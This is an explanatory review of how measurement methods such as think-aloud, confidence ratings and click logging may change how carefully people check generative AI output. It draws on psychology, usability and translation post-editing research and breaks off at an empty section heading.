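# Do think-aloud and process tracing change how carefully people check AI output?

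## What does it mean for a measurement to change how people check AI output?

Generative AI systems often write fluent text that contains mistakes, and the people who use the text usually have to catch them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they do it at least some of the time. Kelley and colleagues also note that little research exists on how people check in everyday settings. Survey answers are a weak guide to what people do, so researchers run verification studies, which measure whether and how people check AI output before they use it.

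Researchers can learn little about how a person checked an AI's output from a verdict of "correct" or "wrong". Many studies therefore use process tracing, which records the steps leading to a judgement, through speech, clicks, keystrokes or gaze, as well as the judgement itself. But people who know they must talk, give ratings or be on camera may check differently than they would have alone.

### One session and its instruments

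Suppose a woman in a verification study reads ten answers from an AI system. Three contain a seeded error, a mistake the researchers inserted to see whether she finds it. Each answer has a link to its source, which she may open. She marks each answer correct or wrong. One answer gives the number of patients in a drug trial as 412, but the source gives 214.

Real studies look much like this. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people fifteen AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and a button beside each answer opened the supporting evidence.

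In its barest form the session yields ten verdicts and perhaps a total time. Anything more needs an instrument, and each instrument adds something to her afternoon:

- With think-aloud, she speaks the whole time. The researcher hears her stumble over the 412. She hears herself too, and has to keep talking.
- With confidence ratings, she scores how sure she is after each verdict. The researcher learns whether she knows when she is guessing, but she now faces a question that she might never have put to herself.
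- A step log stores her clicks and their timing. It asks nothing of her, unless the designers hide the source so that there is a click to log. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put their evidence documents in boxes that people had to click open, partly in order to measure who looked.
- A screen recording also captures the scrolling and the pauses between clicks. She has agreed to it, so she knows that a stranger may watch it later.
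- An observer, in the room or on a call, sees her hesitate and can remind her to keep talking. Her mistakes now have a witness.

The observer effect is reactivity that comes from knowing one is being watched or studied. An observer is its obvious source, but a recording or log that the person knows about could also produce it.

Researchers often use several of these instruments at once. In the first part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a recorded video call, and they rated their confidence on every task. This was a reasonable way to collect ideas, which was the purpose of this part. But if the session made people more careful than usual, the researchers could not have told which instrument was responsible.

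### Changing the checking and misreporting it

Reactivity is a change in behaviour or performance caused by measuring it. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) calls reactivity positive when the measure improves performance on a task and negative when it impairs it. Reactivity is distinct from veridicality, which is how accurately and completely a person's report reflects their thinking. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) divides failures of veridicality into omissions, where people leave out thoughts they had, and fabrications, where they report thoughts they never had.

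A session can have one of these problems without the other. Suppose the woman opens the drug trial's source only because the silence felt awkward and she wanted something to say. Her commentary may be accurate, but it describes checking she would not have done if she weren't thinking aloud. Or suppose she works in silence, as she would at home, and afterwards says she compared the number with the source when she had skimmed past it. Her report is then false, even though the measurement did not change how she checked.

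Reactivity and veridicality also need different tests. To test for reactivity, researchers compare people who verbalize with a control group that does the same task silently. To test for veridicality, they need a second record of the same thinking, and Russo and colleagues consider a test of concurrent reports nearly impossible without one. Studies of AI checking have a slight advantage over most, because a click log can show whether a person who claims to have opened a source did so, though not whether she read it.

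Russo and colleagues argue that researchers should consider reactivity first, since there is little point in checking whether a report is accurate if reporting has already altered the thinking. That seems right for a study of how many errors people catch. But in a study of why people miss errors, a fabricated reason could distort the findings as much as an altered thought process.

### Three kinds of verbal report

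Think-aloud, in the strict sense, means saying one's thoughts as they occur, without explaining or justifying them. Someone checking the drug-trial answer might say, "Four hundred and twelve… where's that… enrolled, two hundred and fourteen. Huh." Such fragments are typical. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give examples from people multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads, such as "carry the 2" and "let's see", and stress that such speech does not form a coherent account.

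In directed verbalization, the person also speaks during the task, but is asked to explain, justify or describe particular things. She might say, "I'm checking the patient number because a small trial would make me trust the result less." She may not have had that reason until the instruction called for one. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) based their model of verbal reports on this difference and predicted that speaking changes thinking only when it requires information the person would not otherwise have attended to.

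In a retrospective report, people explain what they were thinking after they finish the task, often while watching a recording of it. They might say, "I think I opened that one because the number seemed high." The obvious weakness is that they may have forgotten. When Russo and colleagues had students solve visual pattern puzzles, those who thought aloud made an average of 17.7 statements per puzzle, while those who reported immediately afterwards, with only their own answer in front of them, made 4.6. The same experiments found that retrospective reporting can also change accuracy, possibly because people who know they will have to explain their thinking work differently from the start. The participants were students doing puzzles and arithmetic, so the effects may differ in size when people check AI answers, but people checking AI answers surely have the same opportunity to forget.

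A reader cannot tell from a study's label which kind of speech it collected. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) point out in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* that usability testers routinely ask for reasons and feelings and still call the method thinking aloud. Many verification studies come out of the usability-testing tradition. To find out what kind of speech a study collected, a reader has to check the wording of the instructions and anything the experimenter asked during the session.

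### What an instrument could change

Suppose the woman flags two of the three seeded errors and one of the seven correct answers. Her detection rate, the share of wrong items that she flags as wrong, is 67%. Her false alarm rate, the share of correct items that she flags as wrong, is 14%. She has accepted one wrong answer, which is overreliance. Her final accuracy, the share of all ten verdicts that are right, is 80%. Researchers can also record how long she took and how many sources she opened. Kim and colleagues recorded only whether a person clicked on at least one source.

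Studies most often report final accuracy, which can mislead on its own. If seven of ten AI answers are correct, someone who accepts all ten without reading them scores 70%.

An instrument may change one of these outcomes without changing the others. In a judgement task without AI, *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* compared a group that thought aloud with a group whose information searches were tracked by computer. Thinking aloud affected how long people took, but not how much information they looked up, the pattern of their searches, or the accuracy of their judgements. Whether a researcher found think-aloud reactive would therefore have depended on whether they measured time or accuracy.

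In AI checking, too, how often people accept answers and catch errors can change without a reliable difference in accuracy, at least when the interface varies. Irons and colleagues gave one group the full source article, a second group three passages retrieved from it, and a third an AI-written explanation of the answer. Accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, respectively, with no reliable difference between groups. But people accepted 71.5% of the answers with the full article, 64.7% with the passages and 86.5% with the explanation, and those who had the explanation caught far fewer of the errors.

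The researchers in that study discarded a participant's data for an article if the person had hardly opened the evidence, and replaced participants who did this on two or more articles. That is sensible for studying how well people use the evidence. But with these exclusions, the study, and any other that borrows its design, can show little about whether people look at the evidence at all, which is what an instrument might change.

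### More discerning, or only more suspicious

A higher detection rate sounds like better checking, but people can also raise it by flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for judgements on uncertain evidence, separates the two possibilities. It assumes that each answer gives the checker some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and that she flags it when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart wrong and correct answers lie for her. The criterion, written c, measures where she has set the threshold. With H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the usual formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026), are:

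d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate to a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. A positive c means the checker is reluctant to flag. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the calculations.

Suppose a silent control group detects 50% of the seeded errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers, while a think-aloud group detects 65% and wrongly flags 20%. For the silent group, d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28, and c is −½(0 − 1.28) = 0.64. For the think-aloud group, d′ is 0.39 − (−0.84) = 1.23, and c is −½(0.39 − 0.84) = 0.23. The last row of the table shows what real improvement would look like. Accuracy is calculated with three in ten answers wrong.

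| Group (invented figures) | Detection | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent control | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Thinking aloud | 65% | 20% | 1.23 | 0.23 | 75.5% |
| Thinking aloud, if people had become more discerning | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 | 82.5% |

Detection rose by fifteen points, but sensitivity barely changed. Thinking aloud made these people more suspicious of the answers but no better at telling wrong ones from right ones. Their accuracy fell slightly because most answers were correct, so the extra false alarms outnumbered the extra errors caught. More suspicion may still be useful where a missed error is dangerous and a needless second look takes little effort. But a researcher who reports only the detection rate will describe this added suspicion as greater skill at finding errors.

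The averages published by Irons and colleagues allow a rough version of the same calculation on real data. Assuming 30% of the answers were wrong, people with the full article caught about 74% of the errors and flagged about 9% of the correct answers. People with the AI explanation caught about 41% and flagged about 2%. d′ is then about 2.0 with the article and 1.8 with the explanation, while c is about 0.35 and 1.2. These are group averages, and the second d′ is uncertain because its false alarm rate is so close to zero, but people with the explanation seem to have missed more errors mostly because they were more willing to accept what they read.

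Comparing c across studies requires checking what each study counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts following correct AI advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. Compared with counting the rejection of incorrect advice as a hit, this leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in this paper means a person tends to reject the AI's advice.

### A shift in level and a distorted comparison

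Most verification studies compare interfaces, so it matters whether thinking aloud affects checking equally with each one. If it raises error detection by ten percentage points with both interfaces, the overall level of checking shifts. The study then overestimates how many errors people catch in ordinary use, but the difference between the interfaces stays the same. If thinking aloud raises detection by twenty points with one interface and not at all with the other, it distorts that difference. The distortion can hide a real difference, create a false one, or lead the researcher to recommend the worse interface.

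French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, also argue that reactivity does not by itself bias the comparison between two groups in trials of health interventions. Bias can arise when researchers measure the groups differently, when the measurement works in a similar way to the intervention, or when people are already near the top of the scale. The last condition could easily apply to AI checking. By the rough calculation above, people with retrieved passages caught about 81% of the errors and people with the AI explanation about 41%. A measurement that made everyone more suspicious would have much more room to raise the catch rate in the explanation group, so the explanations would look less harmful than they are.

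Measurement can also create a difference between conditions that would otherwise be absent. Double and Birney describe a problem-solving experiment in which a hard-to-read font helped people on screen and hindered them on paper, but only when the researchers collected confidence ratings. They worry more broadly that giving a rating draws attention to whatever cue the experimenter has varied. In a study of AI checking, that cue might be a certainty score beside the AI's answer, and people who must repeatedly rate their own confidence may start to look at that score. This is still a conjecture for AI checking, because the evidence comes from memory and reasoning tasks. A study could test it by running interfaces with and without the certainty score, each with and without confidence ratings.

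## Does thinking aloud change accuracy, or only speed?

For several decades, most psychologists have accepted that plain thinking aloud slows people down a little but doesn't change the quality of their work. They base this view on a theory of how people turn thoughts into speech and on many experiments with puzzles, arithmetic and memory tests. Hardly any of this work involved judging someone else's answer, let alone an AI's. Researchers studying how people check AI output can therefore treat the same effect as a prediction to test, and can use the earlier work to anticipate some problems.

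### What it takes to speak a thought

The theory comes from Ericsson and Simon, who later expanded it into a book, *Protocol Analysis* (1993). They start from short-term memory, which holds whatever a person is attending to, and put its capacity at perhaps four familiar items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might hold "45", then "7", then a carried 3, then "315", each for a second or two before something newer replaces it. In this model, speaking a thought means reading out part of what short-term memory holds at that moment. Whether speaking disturbs the thinking depends on how much work it takes to get from the item in memory to the words, and Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels.

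At Level 1, the thought is already in words. A checker who is silently repeating "four hundred and twelve" while she looks for the number in a source only has to say it aloud. The model predicts that doing so won't change her thinking or slow her down.

At Level 2, people are attending to something that isn't in words, such as the slope of a line in a chart, and finding a name for it takes time. The model therefore predicts that they work more slowly. It also predicts that their commentary is patchy, because they stop talking when the task needs their full attention, and that they go through largely the same steps as they would in silence.

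At Level 3, people are instructed to report more than what they are currently attending to. They may have to give reasons, which they often have to work out on the spot, or report only certain kinds of information. In Ericsson and Simon's example, a driving experiment, people had to report every traffic hazard they saw, so they had to keep checking whether what they noticed counted as a hazard. The model predicts that such instructions may change the thinking itself, most of all when people would not otherwise have had the requested information in mind.

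Strict think-aloud covers Levels 1 and 2, and directed verbalization is Level 3. A verification study can move from the first to the second without ever asking participants for reasons. For example, "Tell me whenever something looks off" has the same structure as the driving instruction. Participants who follow it have to keep checking whether anything looks off, which is the behaviour the study is trying to measure. Ericsson and Simon also warn that asking for one type of information can hint at which parts of the task matter.

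Steps that a person has practiced many times do not pass through short-term memory, so the person cannot report them. An experienced editor, for example, may know at a glance that a citation is wrong. According to the model, thinking aloud should not alter her work, but the researcher will learn very little from the recording.

The early tests mostly supported the model. In an experiment by Karpf (1973), which Ericsson and Simon review, 40 people thought aloud and 20 worked silently while learning which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, determined the right answer. Those who thought aloud solved about as many problems as those who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. This fits Level 2, since the material was visual but easy to name. Newell and Simon (1972) compared seven people who thought aloud while searching for logic proofs with 64 who had worked silently at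 another university. Both groups reached the same dead ends about equally often.

One result that fits less well comes from Ericsson's own experiments with a sliding-tile puzzle, where people who thought aloud made more moves on the first several problems, as if the silent group had planned further ahead. But those who thought aloud also had to tell an experimenter which tile to move, while the silent group sat alone at a keyboard, so thinking aloud may not have caused the difference.

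### The average over many experiments

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the model on a much larger scale in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* They pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who verbalized with people who worked silently. For plain thinking aloud, the average correlation between speaking and performance was r = −.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. People who gave explanations did better than silent controls. Both thinking aloud and explaining tended to slow people down.

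A correlation of −.03 converts to d ≈ −0.06 by the usual formula, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so the average person thinking aloud scored about 0.06 standard deviations below the average person working silently. If half of all participants succeed at their task, the same correlation corresponds to success rates of 48.5% for people thinking aloud and 51.5% for people working silently. Few researchers would care about a gap that small, and if each participant judged a single AI answer, a study would need more than 4,000 people per group to detect it reliably.

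Hertzum and Holmegaard report that the think-aloud average covers 47 studies with 1,995 participants, and the explanation average covers 27 studies with 875. Treating the 1,995 participants as one sample gives a 95% interval for r of roughly −.07 to .01, which corresponds to a success rate between seven percentage points lower and one point higher with thinking aloud. This range is narrow, but the calculation ignores differences between studies, so it describes only the average. Russo and colleagues had earlier suspected that researchers who find think-aloud reactive in their own experiments tend not to pursue or publish the finding, which would leave such results underrepresented in meta-analyses.

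The size of the benefit from explaining is less certain. Hertzum and Holmegaard put it at 24% of the variation in performance, which would mean a correlation of about .49, a very large effect for a change of instructions. It is easy to confuse 24% of the variation with a correlation of .24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation and would be a more ordinary result. Either effect would be far larger than that of plain thinking aloud.

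### What an average near zero can hide

The average effect of −.03 could mean that thinking aloud affects no one, or that it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An experiment by Russo and colleagues shows how the second could happen. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem, with 45 scored trials of each, and varied whether the students worked silently, thought aloud or reported afterwards. The think-aloud instructions met Ericsson and Simon's standards, and the experimenter had to prompt a silent student only about once in 50 trials.

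They chose the tasks to test the model. Anagrams and gambles involve letters and numbers that people can hold in words, so thinking aloud should at most have slowed them down. In a typical gamble, students had to decide whether a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30 had the higher expected payoff. To think aloud while solving Raven's matrices, the visual pattern puzzles common in intelligence tests, people have to put shapes into words. In the addition task, students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, column by column, without looking back. Ericsson and Simon had themselves warned that speech could disrupt a task that puts such a heavy load on memory.

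| Task | Expected from the model | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent → aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Slowing at most | 20 points higher | 33.8 → 41.2 s (+22%) |
| Anagrams | Slowing at most | No reliable change | 14.2 → 20.4 s (+44%) |
| Mental addition | Possible disruption | 14 points lower | 14.8 → 15.9 s (+7%) |
| Raven's matrices | Possible disruption | No reliable change | 35.8 → 38.4 s (+7%) |

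Across all four tasks together, thinking aloud made no reliable difference to accuracy, but that average combined a gain of 20 points on gambles with a loss of 14 on addition. The model predicted the loss but not the gain, and thinking aloud did not reduce accuracy on the pictorial task, which had looked risky. Russo and colleagues concluded that theory could not yet identify the safe tasks in advance, and that researchers have to run a silent control to find out.

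Each student did each task under only one condition, so every accuracy comparison is between two groups of six people. The analysis adjusts for differences in students' overall ability, but it cannot fully adjust for a student who happens to be quick at multiplication. The 20-point gain on gambles deserves attention, but a repeat of the study would probably find a different number.

Russo and colleagues speculate about four possible causes. Speaking competes with the task for mental resources, which could explain why accuracy fell on addition. Hearing themselves may help people remember partial results. Describing a method out loud may lead them to improve it. And people may work harder when they know their errors will be recorded. Russo and colleagues think this last cause may have helped with the gambles. Multiplying two-digit numbers in one's head is tedious, and anyone can avoid it by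 picking the bigger prize or the better odds, but that shortcut is harder to take when someone is listening to every step. In the example above, the expected payoffs are $2.21 and $2.32, and a student who picked the bigger prize would have chosen wrongly.

The effect can also depend on who is thinking aloud. In *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, Fox and Charness (2010) gave 30 younger and 31 older adults a short form of Raven's matrices, along with other tasks. The older adults did much better on the matrices when they thought aloud (d = 0.73), but the younger adults, much like Russo's students, did not. That gain equals about 11 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. A second experiment with 30 older adults (average age 73) found a larger gain (d = 0.92). Thinking aloud made no difference on the other tasks, which according to Double and Birney included learning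 word pairs, comparing drawings of cubes and mental multiplication. Fox and Charness suspected that speech helps older adults shut out irrelevant information, but found no support for this when they tested it.

They found a very large effect twice, but only in one age group and on one task, and they did not learn why. That is too little evidence to predict that older people catch more AI errors when they think aloud. Still, researchers who run a verification study across a wide range of ages have some reason to analyze older participants separately before reporting that think-aloud made no difference.

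The effect of thinking aloud may also depend on how people are interrupted. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes by guessing, 16 of them thinking aloud. On most tasks, an unrelated matching problem interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds, announced by a sound, a white square on the screen, or both. Overall, thinking aloud had no reliable effect on the share of codes they broke or the time they took, and time limits did not change this. But people thinking aloud took 3.7 seconds to deal with an interruption, against 3.4 for the silent group. When the square alone announced interruptions, the think-aloud group broke 63% of the codes, against 39% for the silent group.

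That second difference is large and a little strange, because the same comparison showed almost no difference when the interruption came with a sound. Hertzum and Holmegaard consider whether talking and listening compete for the same channel, but concede that their solution rates do not support this, since thinking aloud helped when the interruption was purely visual. With 16 people per group and four types of interruption, the difference could be due to chance. The slower response to interruptions is easier to believe. Someone who thinks aloud while checking an AI's report may also take slightly longer to switch away from it when interrupted, but the code-breaking task does not show whether she would then miss more errors.

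### Material that is hard to put into words

Some psychologists make the more specific objection that describing something visual can damage a person's grasp of it. Ali and Peebles (2013) recount the classic case in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) found that people who had described a face they had seen were later worse at recognizing it than people who had not. They called this verbal overshadowing and proposed that attention moves to the features that are easy to name and away from the rest.

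Ericsson (2002) replied that these experiments prescribe what people must talk about, whereas proper thinking aloud leaves people free to voice whatever comes to mind. Having to describe a face in detail is directed verbalization, which Ericsson and Simon never claimed was harmless. The reply is fair, but it doesn't address an experiment by Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), which Hertzum and Holmegaard describe. People who verbalized solved fewer spatial problems than silent controls, but did no worse on verbal ones. If that holds up, putting images into words can reduce accuracy as well as speed. Description sometimes helps, though. Ericsson and Simon cite a study by Freund in which people who described scenes recognized them much better afterwards.

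Ali and Peebles tested a task closer to office work. Sixty students, in four groups of fifteen, interpreted six line graphs with three variables each. The first group thought aloud with the experimenter present, the second thought aloud alone, and the third thought aloud and then summarized what they had understood. The fourth studied each graph in silence and explained it afterwards. The silent group interpreted more graphs correctly than the first group. The other two think-aloud groups scored close to the first group, so the experimenter's presence probably didn't cause the lower accuracy.

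Ali and Peebles counted a graph as misread if the person made incorrect statements and never corrected them. This scoring could count against people who talk throughout, because they voice half-formed ideas that people who speak only at the end have had time to discard. The summary group partly answers this objection, since its members also gave a final account and did not do clearly better for it. But with fifteen people per group, Ali and Peebles go too far in calling the demonstration definitive. The result is still worth taking seriously for anyone who asks people to think aloud while comparing an AI's description of a chart with the chart.

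The closest evidence on finding errors, rather than solving puzzles, comes from X-rays. In *Does the thinking aloud condition affect the search for pulmonary nodules?*, Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues (2012) asked seven academics in medical radiation science to mark small growths on 30 chest X-rays, once while thinking aloud and once not. They found no significant difference in accuracy, measured by both detections and false alarms, though thinking aloud made the task take longer. When thinking aloud, the readers also took longer to first look at a growth, and that first look was shorter. This was a pilot with seven people, so it could have missed a fairly large effect on accuracy. Still, searching an X-ray for a growth is more like looking for a wrong number than solving anagrams is.

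### How much the null results rule out

More recent experiments have also found little or no effect. The most relevant, reported in *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), used questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as "If you pass the runner in second place, what place are you in?" Many people think "first" before they see that it must be second. A fluent AI answer is tempting in a similar way, because it is ready at once, and it may also be wrong. Byrd and colleagues randomly assigned 99 people on a university campus to think aloud or not while they answered ten such questions. They detected no effect on the number of correct answers or on how often people gave the tempting wrong answer.

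In about 28% of the recorded cases where someone gave the tempting wrong answer, the person had audibly reconsidered or given a reason before settling on it. Participants in a verification study may therefore check an output and still reach the wrong verdict.

Two details weaken the comparison between the groups. After every question, people in both groups also had to say whether they had thought of the tempting answer at any point. After a few rounds, the silent group had good reason to be on guard, which may have left little for thinking aloud to improve. The groups were also small, with 47 people thinking aloud and 52 silent, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.56 standard deviations or larger. The paper's second study repeated the think-aloud condition online but had no silent group, so it doesn't help with this comparison.

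Garg, Shelat and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the black box*, studied thinking aloud without a task. They had 111 students spend 15 minutes saying whatever came to mind and 15 minutes thinking silently. Only three of 21 qualities of thought differed between the two conditions (how private the thoughts were, how often the mind went blank and how hard the session felt), and only one of 18 topics (love and sex). People changed the subject about as often in both. A second study with 102 people replicated the finding on changes of subject and found no difference in reported mental load. These results support the idea that people can voice their thoughts without altering them, but they don't bear directly on accuracy because participants had no task to get right or wrong.

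Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, but researchers sometimes treat it as stronger. For example, *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy* compares two samples of student teachers, one of which had thought aloud. On the questions that both samples answered, the averages were 54.4% and 58.5%, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations that was not significant. The researchers took this to suggest that thinking aloud did not affect performance. But a calculation from their test result shows that the data are compatible with a true difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations in one direction or about 0.26 in the other. The comparison is also weaker because the samples came from separate studies instead of random assignment.

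Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, argue that only an equivalence test can properly support a claim of no reactivity. In this test, researchers first decide how small an effect would have to be for them to ignore it, and then test whether the data exclude anything larger. Godfroid and Spino were studying people who read in a second language. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* cites the judgement that reactivity in applied linguistics is "dependent on a host of variables". Since most checking of AI output is reading, the same may be true of checking.

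### Asking people for reasons

The evidence that asking for reasons changes performance is much stronger. Ericsson and Simon review a series of experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another under strict rules. Gagné and Smith (1962) required some people to state a reason for every move while they practised on two to five disks. They solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves than the others, and afterwards did far better on a six-disk puzzle. Gagné and Smith thought the requirement had simply forced people to think.

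Wilder and Harvey (1971) then tested whether speaking mattered. They told some people to state their reasons aloud and firmly told others to state them silently. Both groups needed fewer moves than the controls and did equally well, so the gain came from having to find a reason, not from saying it aloud. Both groups also took about as long as the controls, so extra time on the puzzle doesn't explain the gain.

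If Wilder and Harvey are right, a written question in a verification study, such as a box under each AI answer that reads "Why do you trust this?", will have much the same effect as a spoken one, because the person has to come up with a reason either way. Putting the question on a form would therefore do little to avoid the effects of think-aloud.

People do not always comply, though. In a third experiment, Davis, Carey and colleagues (1968) asked participants for reasons at the start and never repeated the request. The request made no difference on the practice puzzle, although people still did better on the later, harder one. Ericsson and Simon suspect that participants may ignore such an instruction when the puzzle is demanding and nobody enforces the request. A single instruction at the start of a session probably has less effect than a question repeated with every answer.

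Education researchers have turned the same effect into a teaching method. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra and colleagues, 2018) pooled experiments that prompted students to explain material to themselves, and found an average benefit to learning of g = 0.55. Since g is close to d, the average student with prompts did better than about 71% of those without. In *Thinking aloud* (McClintock, Pesco and Martin-Chang, 2014), 24 children, half of them with a language impairment, put their understanding of a story into words as they went along. They answered every type of comprehension question better than they did after uninterrupted reading. The researchers call the procedure a think-aloud, but asking children to voice their understanding is closer to asking them to explain.

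Learning and comprehension differ from error detection, because a person can understand an AI's answer perfectly and still not notice that it is false. Someone who explains to herself why a claim makes sense may even become more convinced of it. Similarly, Hertzum and Holmegaard mention work by Wilson and Schooler (1991) suggesting that people who have to give reasons may look for the option they can best defend rather than the best one. A fluent AI answer often comes with its own justification, so asking "Why do you trust this?" could make people more accepting, while asking "What might be wrong with this?" could make them more suspicious. Neither question would necessarily make them better at telling good answers from bad ones.

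Giving reasons can also hurt performance when time is short. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe a firefighting simulation by Dickson, McLennan and Omodei (2000), in which people who gave reasons for their actions did worse than people who did not verbalize. Those who only thought aloud fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. Perhaps explaining helps only when a person has time to use the better plan it produces. A prompt to give reasons might therefore help someone who checks AI output at leisure but hinder someone who checks it five minutes before a deadline.

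### From solving problems to checking answers

If checking were like the tasks in these experiments, a plain think-aloud would add between a few per cent and 50 per cent to the time each answer takes, and would leave detection and false alarms about the same. Repeatedly asking people for their reasons would probably change how they check, so researchers should regard those questions as an experimental treatment. But checking differs from most of these tasks in at least two ways, and both make the forecast for plain think-aloud less certain.

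People can usually choose how much effort to put into checking. A puzzle requires even a lazy participant to produce an answer, but someone checking AI output already has one and can accept it without doing anything. A method such as thinking aloud can therefore change how much checking people do, even if it has no effect on how well they do it. The closest laboratory tasks are those with a tempting shortcut, and their results are mixed. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 points on the gambles, where people could skip the multiplication. It had no detectable effect on Byrd and colleagues' trick questions, where people could go with the first answer that came to mind. The trick-question experiment had far more people in each group, but its result is less conclusive because the silent group also faced a question about the lure (the tempting wrong answer) each time.

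People checking AI output can also usually stop when they like, whereas in most of the laboratory tasks someone who works more slowly just finishes later. Someone who has set aside ten minutes for an AI's report will get through less of it if thinking aloud slows her down. If she could silently look up ten claims at a minute each, a slowdown of 22%, as on the gambles, would leave her time for eight, and a slowdown of 44%, as on the anagrams, for about seven. She could then miss more errors even if she checked each claim just as well. Russo and colleagues cite an experiment by Fryer (1941) in which people thinking aloud solved fewer problems in a fixed period, though it is unclear whether they were slower or made more mistakes. Fox, Ericsson and Best found that thinking aloud made no more difference in 12 studies with time limits than in 35 without, but they took this as a sign that the limits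 had left people enough time. People checking AI output on a busy working day may not have enough.

Thinking aloud may also affect when people stop checking. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2015), in *Thinking aloud influences perceived time*, asked people to estimate how long they had spent on code-breaking tasks. Silent participants overestimated the time by 94% on average, and those thinking aloud by 47%. If people stop checking when the task feels too long, they might continue longer while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud could then reduce checking in studies with a fixed session length but increase it in studies where participants choose when to stop.

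## What happens when people think aloud while correcting a text they did not write?

Translation researchers have asked people to think aloud since the mid-1980s. By 2011, when Sun reviewed the method in *Think-aloud-based translation process research*, it had led to more than 150 journal articles. Some of the tasks studied are closer to checking AI output than any puzzle is. A post-editor corrects a machine translation, and a reviser corrects another person's translation. Both start with a finished text and have to find where it departs from the source. Researchers can identify the errors in advance, log every keystroke and record what the person says while working.

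Unlike most people who use AI, post-editors and revisers have the job of finding errors, and they usually have the source text open beside the draft. Studies of their work can therefore show how well people check when they set out to, but not whether they would choose to check. In many of the experiments, participants write the translation themselves, which resembles checking only when they read through the result.

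### Slower work in smaller pieces

Krings ran the first detailed study of post-editing in 1989 and 1990 and reported it in *Repairing Texts* (2001). *Problem solving activities in post-editing and translation from scratch* (Nitzke, 2019) describes the design. The study comprised 13 experiments with 52 participants, most of them students of technical translation in Hildesheim, Germany. Some corrected machine translations of texts about household appliances, with or without the original in front of them, and others translated such texts from scratch. Nearly all worked with pen and paper. Most thought aloud, but one control group gave no verbal reports.

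Those who thought aloud took about 30% longer than those who worked silently. O'Brien's *Machine Translatability and Post-Editing Effort* (2004) gives the figure as almost 33%. Krings considered any other influence on the work minor, but O'Brien notes that people thinking aloud also went back more often to delete or insert something. That matters in a study of checking, because the extra changes could mean that people found more errors, or that they tried out more wordings for the same ones. O'Brien wanted to measure how long post-editors take and how much they delete and insert, so she rejected think-aloud and logged keystrokes instead.

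The comparison probably rests on few people, since 52 participants across 13 experiments is an average of four per experiment. It is still the only comparison in this section between thinking aloud and working silently while correcting a text that someone or something else produced.

In Jakobsen's (2003) *Effects of think aloud on translation speed, revision and segmentation*, four master's students and five expert translators each translated two texts from Danish into English and two from English into Danish. They thought aloud for one of the two texts in each direction, while software logged their keystrokes. Thinking aloud slowed them by about 25%. It had no significant effect on how much they revised their own drafts, though with nine people only a large effect would have been easy to see. Vieira (2015), in *Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, adds that the translations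 tended to be better when Jakobsen's participants thought aloud.

Surprisingly, both students and experts worked through the text in smaller segments when they thought aloud. This may be partly because Jakobsen defined segments by pauses in typing. If a translator stops typing to finish a remark, the analysis counts a new segment even if she had planned the whole sentence at once.

Translation researchers disagree about whether working in smaller segments, if thinking aloud does cause this, means that the thinking itself has changed. Sun, Li and Zhou (2020), in *Effects of thinking aloud on cognitive effort in translation*, say it does not, and compare it to walking the usual path more slowly and with shorter steps. They would count it as a change if a translator rendered a metaphor literally in silence but paraphrased it when thinking aloud. This distinction is reasonable for translation,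 but segment size could matter more for checking. Many errors, such as a wrong number, fit inside one phrase, but others appear only when the reader considers two distant sentences together, as when an AI's summary contradicts its own opening paragraph. Someone who works phrase by phrase might catch the first kind as often as before but miss more of the second. No study described here sorted errors in this way.

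### Thirteen students, silent first

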